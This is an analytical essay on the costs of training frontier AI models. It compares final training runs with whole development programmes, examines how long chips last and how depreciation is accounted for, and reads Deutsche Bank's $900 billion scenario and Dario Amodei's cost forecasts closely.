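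Even when a developer rents a cluster, somebody has to pay for the whole of it. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026. That is more than their operations bring in, so even these companies increasingly rely on outside money. Such money has been available so far, and in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. But Anthropic already has large revenues to reassure cluster owners and lenders. A newcomer without customers would have to persuade them to accept more of the risk, or raise enough money to cover a long contract itself.

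## The case for counting the whole development programme

A newcomer that had secured a cluster would still have to know what to run on it. It would have to choose the model's design, data mix, order of training stages and many other settings, and a bad choice can waste months of the cluster's time. Developers make these choices by experiment, and they pay for the failed experiments too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it settled on the later training stages of its Tülu 3 model, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article by one of its researchers. Only one of those models would count toward the cost of the final run. A rival that doesn't already know which choices work therefore has to pay for much more than a final run, including research staff, data and computing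 for experiments.

The price of a final training run can fall while spending on development rises. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 as a whole. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked only the final runs would have recorded a decrease over that period.

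### OpenAI's computing bill for 2024

The $5 billion comes from Epoch AI's reconstruction, based on reports in The Information and The New York Times. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The reports also listed $1 billion for research computing, but this was amortized over "multiple years", which suggests that OpenAI's charge for the year was smaller than its bill. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, so the full research bill would be $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them as $5 billion of research and development (R&D) computing.

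To find out how much of this spending went to final training runs, Epoch AI listed the main models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This window is a quarter later than the spending period because models come out some time after they are trained.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI knew more about the cluster used to train the model than about its training FLOP, partly because it had satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It therefore estimated the cost by multiplying three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

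Epoch AI estimated the cost of the other models from their training compute, often with very wide ranges. It put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Sora Turbo, a video generator, anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. It estimated that the reasoning models o1 and o3 took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they started from. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

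Some of the inputs are weak. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Press reports described the company as heavily unprofitable, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, which is consistent with computing costs of about $6 billion.

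The guess that OpenAI spread its research bill over two years makes little difference. If it was three years, R&D computing cost $6 billion and the final runs took 8% of it. If the $1 billion was the whole research bill, the final runs took 12.5%. The estimate for GPT-4.5 matters more, because with all three inputs at the top of their ranges, that run alone would have cost $1.2 billion. That is still less than a quarter of the R&D total. The figure of one tenth could easily be wrong, but only much larger errors would make final runs the main expense.

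What the other $4.5 billion paid for is less clear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes most of OpenAI's 2024 computing to experiments in a heading. But the $4.5 billion is what remains after subtracting the final training runs, and Epoch AI has since explained that it also includes basic research and the generation of artificial training data. All of this belongs in development cost, though experiments alone must have cost less than $4.5 billion.

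### Evidence from other developers

In March 2026 Epoch AI extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai. Their stock-market filings gave total spending on R&D computing but not the cost of final runs, so Epoch AI estimated that cost from the FLOP of each released model:

cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed utilization, the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, and again assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, for example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

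Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI puts chip utilization for this stage at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would roughly triple the stage's estimated cost, which could matter for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

By this method, final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Epoch AI could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments used to develop them.

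The totals have problems too. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D computing at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million it uses here for a full year. The full-year figure is therefore probably too low, and the 22.6% too high. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside providers, so it leaves out any hardware the company owns.

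Staff costs would add to both totals. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, compared with $183 million on R&D computing, and MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the nine months. Even if all these employees worked on research, they would account for 25% to 28% of the combined cost of staff and computing, just below the range that Cottier and colleagues found for older models.

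Training logs, unlike company accounts, record what each chip was doing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from Ai2 in two sizes, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million hours, or 82%, and the final runs took the other 1.49 million.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the cost of the larger reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 an hour. They warned that this mostly reflected applying a finished recipe and included no substantial research. At the same hourly price, the whole Olmo 3 programme would cost about $17 million. That total excludes the 4.9 million hours Ai2 used on a supercomputer to generate training data, because the supercomputer's chips are too different from the H100.

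The final runs took an even smaller share of the computing for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, had access to the logs of 3,534 training runs. Final training took less than 4% of the computing, while failed runs and debugging took almost 14%. Developing the text model at Moshi's base, which followed a fairly standard design, took about 6.5 times as much computing as its final run. Developing the main speech model, which was new, took about 40 times as much as its final run.

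| Developer | Period or project | Total R&D computing | Share of final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Kyutai | Moshi | over 3 million chip-hours | under 4% | over 25 |

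All five ratios are above 4, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. They based that range on Meta's infrastructure and on three models from 2020 to 2022: GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM. Training has since gained more stages, and each stage needs its own experiments. At Ai2, development accounted for 68.5% of the computing in the main stage of Olmo 3's training but more than 91% in every post-training stage. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, found that development had only about half the environmental impact of training.

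Part of the gap, however, comes from a difference in units. Cottier and colleagues' range measures computation, while the ratios in the table measure dollars or chip-hours. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, as Epoch AI points out, so development accounts for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Morrison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation, but this must be a mistake, since an idle chip costs money without doing any computation.

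### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training the model took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which it priced at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek described the cluster of 2,048 chips as its own, so the figure is an estimate of what renting them would have cost, not a bill it paid. DeepSeek also stated that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

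Many people ignored these limits. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei objected to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The billions covered whole companies' spending, including clusters and research, while the $6 million covered only the training of one model. He said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, for a few tens of millions of dollars.

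Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek's and was arguing for tighter export controls, but published chip-hours support him. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, according to Interconnects. At $2 an hour, that is $62 million, or eleven times the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's saving was large, but far smaller than the several hundredfold saving suggested by comparing $5.6 million with billions.

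DeepSeek had also spent heavily on hardware. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put its capital expenditure on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two companies used them for trading, research and inference as well as training. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure wrong as a training cost, and likened it to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

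The two sums are compatible. Spread over 50,000 chips and four years of constant use, $1.6 billion comes to about 91 cents per chip-hour. At that rate, the hardware for the 2.788 million chip-hours cost about $2.5 million. The rental figure is about twice that, the usual gap between rental and amortized cost.

Press reports nevertheless treated the hardware estimate as a correction of the training cost. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* used the $1.6 billion as evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had made AI far cheaper. The article also attributed the $6 million to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no computing figure at the time. A headline in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald gave the cost of training DeepSeek as $1.3 billion instead of $6 million, although the $1.3 billion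 was an estimate of the company's spending on servers.

The development cost of DeepSeek-V3 lies somewhere between the cost of its training run and the company's total spending. Interconnects estimated that experiments for the main stage of training took two to four times the reported computing, which would add $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the models DeepSeek used to generate training data and the pay of the paper's 139 technical authors. Interconnects put the cost of running the company for a year at closer to $500 million. V3's share of that depends on how one divides the research between V3 and DeepSeek's other work.

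### When experiments serve several models

The most serious objection to using development cost is that research is hard to divide among models. A better training method goes into every later model, and researchers can use what they learn from a failed experiment for years. Charging the work to the next model released is arbitrary, and charging it in full to every model that benefits would count it several times.

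Epoch AI tried to work out whether GPT-5 had paid for itself. OpenAI made a gross profit of about $2 billion during the model's four months as its flagship, and it spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025. Epoch AI found "no conceptually clean way" to assign part of that R&D spending to GPT-5. It wasn't clear whether to include the earlier work on o1 and o3, or failed experiments that didn't change how OpenAI trained the model.

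Epoch AI settled for counting what OpenAI spent on R&D between releasing o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, which was around $5 billion. GPT-5 fell about $3 billion short of covering that. But Epoch AI also expects some of the research to benefit GPT-6, and if three fifths of the spending should count toward later models, GPT-5 broke even. Starting the count two months earlier would have added perhaps $2 billion. The objection therefore holds against any precise development cost for GPT-5, and against any profit or loss calculated from it.

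The argument for dividing an experiment's cost among the models that use its result is weaker when the question is what a rival must spend. An established company that uses the result in five models can assign a fifth of the cost to each. A newcomer that wants to release one model needs the result before it can start its final training run, so it must pay for the whole experiment unless it can learn the result from somebody else.

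Comparing a company's R&D computing with all its final runs over the same period also avoids most of the problem, because nobody has to assign each experiment to a particular model. The comparison is still biased when spending is growing fast, because much of this year's research is for larger models that will come out later. By Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai spent $183 million of its $216 million in the second half of the period. Epoch AI counted models released up to three months after the period ended, but some of that spending must have gone toward later ones. Z.ai's ratio of 8.1 is therefore probably higher than it would be for a company with steady spending.

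A rival may also be able to learn from others without paying for their experiments. Ai2 published the data, code and training logs for Olmo 3, so someone who only wanted to reproduce its larger reasoning model could expect to pay closer to $2.75 million than $17 million. Interconnects similarly argues that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 would be true at face value if the full data and code were public.

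The leading companies don't publish their methods, but their ideas spread through papers and rumors, and competitors can train on their models' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

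These two companies' spending is still a useful guide for a newcomer. Their R&D computing cost 3% to 4% as much as OpenAI's, so a follower's programme can be far cheaper than a leader's. But their final runs cost only about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. A newcomer that had raised just enough for either company's final run could have paid for less than a quarter of the computing that company used, before hiring anyone.

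## How much of a cluster's price one run uses up

Rearranging the formula for amortized run cost, with energy left out, gives the factor by which a cluster's price exceeds the hardware cost of one run:

cluster price ÷ hardware cost of the run = useful life ÷ (run length × share of the cluster used)

The three-month run in the earlier example used a whole cluster with a four-year life, so the factor was sixteen. The table gives the factor, excluding energy costs, for other runs that use every chip.

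| Useful life | 2-month run | 3-month run | 4-month run | 6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 years | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 years | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 years | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 years | 36 | 24 | 18 | 12 |

On a $100 billion cluster, a single run could use up between $2.8 billion and $25 billion. A run on half the chips would double every figure in the table. Including the cost of energy lowers the figures, mostly where the hardware cost is small. For the invented cluster, it would reduce the 36 in the bottom left corner to 32 but hardly change the 4 in the top right.

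Pilz and colleagues cited evidence that the length of frontier training runs was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. If that continued and clusters' useful lives stayed the same, the share of a cluster's price that one run uses up would double about every two years.

A developer knows how many chips its training run used and for how long, but estimates of the chips' useful life differ by a factor of two or three.

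### How long a chip lasts

The lowest and highest estimates partly measure different things. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gives the physical life of a graphics processor as seven to nine years, its life in the cloud companies' accounts as six years, and the pessimists' figure as three years.

The big cloud companies have been lengthening the lives they assume in their accounts for servers and network equipment since 2020, according to Elder in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*. In 2023, Alphabet extended the assumed life of its data center equipment by a year or two and raised its earnings guidance by $3 billion, although the equipment had not changed. Amazon, the exception, cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, which by the formula above makes a run on them 20% more expensive.

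PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft lengthened its data center lifespans in July 2026 to moderate the effect of its capital spending. A data center's assets age at very different speeds, and a longer life for the building lowers only the building's part of a run's cost, which is the smaller part.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks the assumed lives are much too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and has called the practice "one of the most common frauds of the modern era". Critics who agree put the useful life at two to three years, roughly the time Nvidia takes to release a new generation of chips. With that life, a three-month run on the hypothetical $10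 billion cluster would use up $830 million to $1.25 billion of hardware, compared with $417 million with a six-year life.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed at a conference on November 18, 2026, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft's reported profits depend on how long its hardware stays productive, so Nadella's claim alone shouldn't settle the question, but there is independent evidence on how long chips survive.

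Much of the evidence on how long chips last comes from retirement dates. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after Nvidia launched them. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies kept the K80 for about seven. Zeoli says none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. The dates somewhat overstate how long an individual chip is used, since a company that buys a chip two years after launch and retires it nine years after launch has used it for seven.

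Chips also fail less often than people often assume. Zeoli uses replacement data from Delta, an American research supercomputer whose operators replaced six of 1,056 cards. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, though the H100 rate is based on only about two replacements and could easily be several times too low. A widely repeated figure of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. It counts interruptions rather than replacements, and engineers can clear most memory errors with a restart. Faulty processors and their memory stopped that run 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred chips. Even if 9% of chips failed each year, more than half the chips in a cluster would survive for six years.

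Rajgopal objects to the companies' defense, arguing that old chips that still work prove neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment earns enough. A six-year life with equal yearly charges implies that a chip is as useful in its sixth year as in its first. Zeoli thinks the accounts go wrong here, because a chip earns most of its money early. None of the big cloud companies' depreciation schedules reflects that, so their current profit margins look better than they should, even if six years is a fair estimate of the chip's whole life.

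Chip age matters for training costs because developers often train frontier models on new chips and use the chips for other work later. If a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, as in the write-down curve of Cottier and colleagues, a four-month run on new chips uses up 10.2% of their purchase price. Equal monthly charges would give the same result with a useful life of 3.3 years. If the chips are two years old when the run begins, it uses up only 5.3% of their original price, which corresponds to a useful life of 6.2 years.

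So a critic who says a chip lasts three years and an accountant who says six could both be reasonable, if they are describing the same chip at different ages. Three years is closer for estimating the cost of a frontier run on new hardware. Assuming a six-year life would give almost half the cost that the curve gives.

Two accounting rules make it harder to take a useful life straight from a company's accounts. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable, and considers these rules the bigger problem for investors. The first is that American standards don't require a company to depreciate each component of an asset over its own life. A single reported life may therefore cover both chips and equipment that lasts much longer, and applying it to the chips alone would underestimate how much of their price a run uses up.

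Under the second rule, a change of estimate affects only future years. Suppose the owner of the $10 billion cluster assumes a four-year life, but decides after two years that the hardware will last six in total. Half the price has yet to be charged, and the owner spreads it over the four remaining years. The yearly charge falls from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion. A three-month run cost $625 million before the change and costs $313 million after it, on the same chips. Had the owner assumed six years from the start, both runs would have cost $417 million. All these methods charge $10 billion in total, but they divide it differently among the models trained on the cluster.

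### What chip rents imply about useful life

Customers will rent an old chip only if it is still useful, so rental prices can test estimates of chip life without relying on anyone's accounts. Prices in 2026 were evidence against the shortest estimates. The price of renting a graphics processor for a year had risen by about a third over the previous twelve months, according to Deutsche Bank figures reported by 张 in *生存还是毁灭？*. The H100 prices given earlier also rose.

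The rent for an H100 went up, although a two-year life implies that one bought at the start of 2024 should have been worthless by the start of 2026. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 that is always busy brings in about $24,000 a year. Its electricity costs less than $900 a year, at 1.6 kilowatts and six cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner has little reason to switch it off unless the site is short of power and a newer chip would earn more from the same supply.

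A large enough rise in rents can offset the value a chip loses in a year of aging. For example, an owner might expect to rent out a chip for four more years. If the rent rises by a third during the first year, and everyone expects the new rent to last, the remaining three years will bring in as much as the owner originally expected from all four. Leaving aside interest and running costs, the chip has lost no value. By this measure, a training run lasting that whole year would have used up no hardware value, even though the owner gave up a year's rent to do it. During a shortage, rental cost is a better measure of what a run costs the owner than any depreciation schedule.

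By the same arithmetic, if rents fell by a third, the chip would lose half its value in the year, twice the 25% that an even four-year write-down would charge. Rents in 2026 reflected a shortage of newer chips. By 정's figures, the H100 rented for a little less than half as much as the B200, which is one generation newer. Customers can move between the two, so if a larger supply of new chips lowered the B200's rent, the H100's would probably fall too.

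So the rents are good evidence against a two-year life and fairly good evidence against three. They can't yet confirm a six-year life, because even the oldest H100s were only about four years old in late 2026. An owner also earns nothing from a chip's long life unless customers rent it, and *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) makes a similar point.

### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's research institute published estimates of both a cluster's price and a training run's cost in a report on when superintelligence might arrive, an outcome the bank treats as a scenario rather than its main forecast. Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026) summarizes the calculation.

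The bank assumed that training a model with artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would take 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. To finish in four months on Nvidia's current Vera Rubin hardware, a developer would need about 7.8 million chips and 26 gigawatts of power. The hardware would cost about $900 billion, more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to invest in 2026. If technology kept improving and costs kept falling, the computing and power hardware might cost $200 billion by 2030, and a single training run about $20 billion.

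The number of chips is plausible, but it depends on training with four-bit numbers, a very coarse format that allows fast calculation. Four months is about 10.5 million seconds, so each chip would have to do 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Nvidia rates the Rubin chip at 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for four-bit training. The bank's figure is 35% of that peak, within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. With eight-bit numbers, the chip's peak is half as high, so the run would need either twice as many chips or eight months, and eight months would double the share of the hardware's life that the run takes.

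The bank's figures imply 3.3 kilowatts of power per chip. By comparison, a plan that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in 2025 covered at least 10 gigawatts, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would involve as many as 5 million chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *openai shows us the money*. That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the bank's cluster would need only about 16 gigawatts.

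The disagreement may come from how Nvidia counted chips. Each Rubin chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and at the time of the announcement Nvidia named its planned Rubin rack after the 144 pieces rather than the 72 chips. If Huang was counting pieces, the plan allowed 4 kilowatts per chip rather than 2, and the bank's figure of 3.3 falls between the two.

Dividing $900 billion by 7.8 million gives about $115,000 per chip, which is too much for the chip and its server alone. One outside estimate puts a Rubin rack at about $5 million. Sina's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* (2026) lists 72 graphics processors per rack, so each would cost about $69,000 with its share of the rack. Adding 23% for the network between racks, as Cottier and colleagues do, raises the price to $85,000 per chip, or about $670 billion for the whole cluster.

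Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt give a similar total. At $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networking for 26 gigawatts would cost $676 billion. Including the facility, land and utility works raises the cost to $38 billion per gigawatt, or $988 billion in total. The bank's $900 billion is near the higher figure, so it probably includes a good deal of power equipment and perhaps buildings. That would also fit Sina's description of the 2030 sum as covering both computing and power hardware.

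### What the run itself would cost

Sina's summary gives no cost per run for today's hardware, but it can be calculated from the cluster's price. If the owner spreads the $900 billion evenly over three years, a four-month run uses up a ninth of it, or $100 billion. Spreading it over four years gives $75 billion per run, and over six years $50 billion. Electricity would add about $4.6 billion at six cents per kilowatt-hour.

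For 2030, the bank gives figures of $200 billion for a cluster and $20 billion for a run, a ratio of ten to one. If the run again takes four months and occupies the whole cluster, this ratio implies that the hardware lasts 40 months, or 3.3 years. The write-down curve of Cottier and colleagues gives the same figure for a four-month run on new chips. The bank may have used such a curve or simply divided by ten. Either way, its ratio is reasonable for new computing hardware, and if it also applied in 2026, the run would cost about $90 billion.

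The implied life of the servers is shorter if much of the money goes to things that last longer than chips. Suppose the $900 billion splits as Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt does, with about $616 billion for servers and networking and $284 billion for everything else, and that everything else lasts 20 years. A four-month run would use up less than $5 billion of the $284 billion. For the total to reach $90 billion, the servers and networking would have to wear out in about 29 months. The bank's figures would then agree with the critics who say two to three years, though the bank may not have intended that.

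The fall from $900 billion to $200 billion, a factor of 4.5, is in line with recent progress. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, the fall would take just under four years, from October 2026 to the middle of 2030. At the 38% a year that Cottier and colleagues used, the hardware would reach $200 billion about a year later. Power equipment doesn't improve the way chips do, so its share of the cost would fall only if new chips needed less electricity for the same work.

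Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, on current trends, clusters for training frontier models will cost over $100 billion by 2030 and could support runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. Deutsche Bank expects ten times as much computation for about twice the money. By the bank's figures for current hardware, a cluster for a 10²⁹ FLOP run would already cost $90 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure for 2030. The bank's reliance on four-bit arithmetic could account for part of the gap between the two forecasts. Both forecasts give the price of a cluster, and they differ on hardware and training methods rather than on what they count.

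A headline about the bank's report gave the cost as "$900 Billion... Per Training Run", but $900 billion is the price of the hardware, and the run would use up about a tenth of that. The headline overstated the run's cost by a factor of 9 to 18, depending on the hardware's useful life, or slightly less if electricity is included.

The mistake is worse for someone who also reads the forecast for 2030, because they would conclude that the cost of a run falls from $900 billion to $20 billion. That would be a 45-fold drop in under four years, or nearly threefold every year. The bank expected the price of the hardware to drop 4.5-fold. The other factor of ten comes entirely from comparing the price of a cluster with the cost of a run.

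### When one run should bear the full price

The headline would have been right if the hardware had no value after the run. A depreciation schedule is a guess at that remaining value. The guess is zero for a machine that can do only one job, or for a government project whose owner has no further work for the chips and never intends to let anyone else use them.

Few AI clusters are like that. Chips that can train one model can also train another or run models for customers. The hardware used to train GPT-4 had a price twenty times the cost of the run, and it had been on the market for almost two years when OpenAI started training. A model as capable as the one in Deutsche Bank's scenario would presumably attract enormous demand and need chips to run on, so the cluster might be worth more after the run than before.

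But a cluster of 7.8 million chips is large enough to affect its own resale value. Huang said 5 million chips was about as many as Nvidia would ship in all of 2025. If the run failed to produce a valuable model and the owner tried to rent out the whole cluster, rents everywhere would probably fall. Under the bank's tenfold ratio, the hardware should still be worth $810 billion after four months. If the extra supply reduced that by a third, the owner would be left with hardware worth $540 billion, and the run would have cost $360 billion instead of $90 billion.

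Waiting to start the run can also add to its cost. Sina reports that some transformers take up to three years to deliver, and nobody could connect 26 gigawatts at once. If chips arrived at a steady rate over two years and the run began when the last one was installed, the hardware would by then have lost about 26% of its purchase price, or $237 billion, on Cottier and colleagues' curve. If the early chips did other useful work in the meantime, that loss should be charged to that work. If the owner kept them idle for the run, the loss should be charged to the run, along with the roughly $68 billion of value that the chips lose during its four months. Together, the two losses come to a little over $300 billion, about a third of the headline's figure, even though the chips remain fully usable afterward.

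## Which sum well-known forecasts meant

We can tell that Deutsche Bank's $900 billion is a cluster price because the bank also gave the number of chips and the length of the run. Most well-known forecasts come from interviews, where the speaker gives a round number and a vague term such as "model", and sometimes the interviewer supplies both.

Forecasters usually start from what a model costs today, and comparing that figure with GPT-4's costs also helps show which cost they mean. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in hardware time and energy, or $60 million to $80 million at rental prices, while the cluster's hardware cost about $800 million. Someone who says the best models of 2023 cost about $100 million is therefore not counting the cluster. They may be counting the run, or the run plus some of the development work.

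Dario Amodei's figures are the most useful to follow because he has repeated and extended them for years. He was not always estimating the cost of the same thing, although the figures look like a single forecast that rises about tenfold a year.

| Date | What Amodei priced | Figures | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | "a $10 billion model" | $10 billion by 2025 | run cost |
| September 2023 | "models" | $100 million now, up to $10 billion in 2025 | run cost |
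| April 2024 | chips multiplied by hours, "to train" | $100 million now, $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | run cost, at rental prices |
| June 2024 | "funding for the models" | $10 or $100 billion in 2025 to 2027 | run cost for the $10 billion, unclear for the $100 billion |
| November 2024 | "scale", then models, then "clusters" | $1 billion now, $100 billion by 2027 | cluster price |
| February 2026 | computing bought for future years | $1 trillion a year, $5 trillion in all | company spending |

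### A price for each model

The phrase "a $10 billion model" dates from August 2023. Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Amodei also expected models costing over $1 billion to appear in 2024. It is unclear from either phrase what the money buys.

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview from the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the leading models had cost about $100 million, and Amodei agreed that this was the right order of magnitude. Amodei also expected spending on the largest models to rise by a factor of about 100, which would take it to $10 billion. But the phrase "$10 billion training runs" is Patel's, and he also put "$10 Billion Models" in the video's title.

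Later in that interview Amodei said that networks of data centers were on course to cost as much as aircraft carriers. The US Navy's newest carrier cost about $13 billion, which is close to the price of a $10 billion model, but the hardware should cost much more than the model. If it costs eight times as much, as it did for GPT-4 on Amodei's $100 million figure, a $10 billion model needs $80 billion of hardware, or about six carriers. The carrier comparison is too loose to settle anything, but it shows how easily people can confuse the two sums in conversation.

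In September, Amodei repeated the forecast in more detail in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). He put the most expensive models at about $100 million, within a factor of two, and expected about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. He combined this hundredfold increase with faster new chips to argue that models would become much more capable. That argument fits run costs, which already reflect how long the chips are used. If he had meant cluster prices, he would also have needed to say whether runs were getting longer.

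In April 2024, Dario Amodei explained his method to Ezra Klein of The New York Times, in a conversation that *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve* (2024) excerpts at length. He said the number of chips multiplied by the time they run "is essentially dollar value", because developers usually rent chips by the hour. He put the cost of training at about $100 million for models of the time, closer to $1 billion for models already in training, and $5 billion to $10 billion for those of 2025 and 2026. These figures are the rental cost of a training run, and he has not defined the sum as clearly in any other statement.

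The $1 billion figure seems somewhat high under that definition. At $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for 500 million chip-hours, or about 170,000 chips for four months. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.5, the most expensive OpenAI model of the following year, is $390 million, although its range extends to $1.2 billion. The $1 billion figure fits no better as a cluster price, since the 40,000 to 100,000 chips used for GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.6 billion to $4 billion. Amodei may have had another model in mind, included experiments, or rounded to the nearest power of ten.

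Klein then asked whether the cost would rise to $100 billion and shut out all but the largest companies. Amodei agreed that building large models was getting more expensive, but he didn't endorse the $100 billion figure.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* quoted Amodei's figures accurately but left out the sentence about renting chips by the hour, which was the only explanation of what the figures counted.

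### "10 or a hundred billion"

Two months later, Amodei gave a top figure ten times higher. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), a podcast from the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he again started from models that cost $100 million, with some in training at "more like a billion". But he introduced the numbers as "the amount of funding for the models", then said "if we go to 10 or a hundred billion" without saying what that sum would cover. He expected that to happen in 2025, 2026 or maybe 2027.

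The $10 billion is still probably the cost of a training run. When the interviewer, Nicolai Tangen, asked whether a model would cost that much the next year, Amodei said training for models of that order could start in 2025.

It is less clear what Amodei meant by $100 billion. In the earlier example, a run that costs $1.1 billion to rent uses a $10 billion cluster, so a $100 billion run would need a cluster worth about $900 billion, the same as Deutsche Bank's figure. Amodei could have meant a run of that size, but it seems more likely that he was either naming the next power of ten or already thinking of clusters, since by November he had given the same sum and year for clusters.

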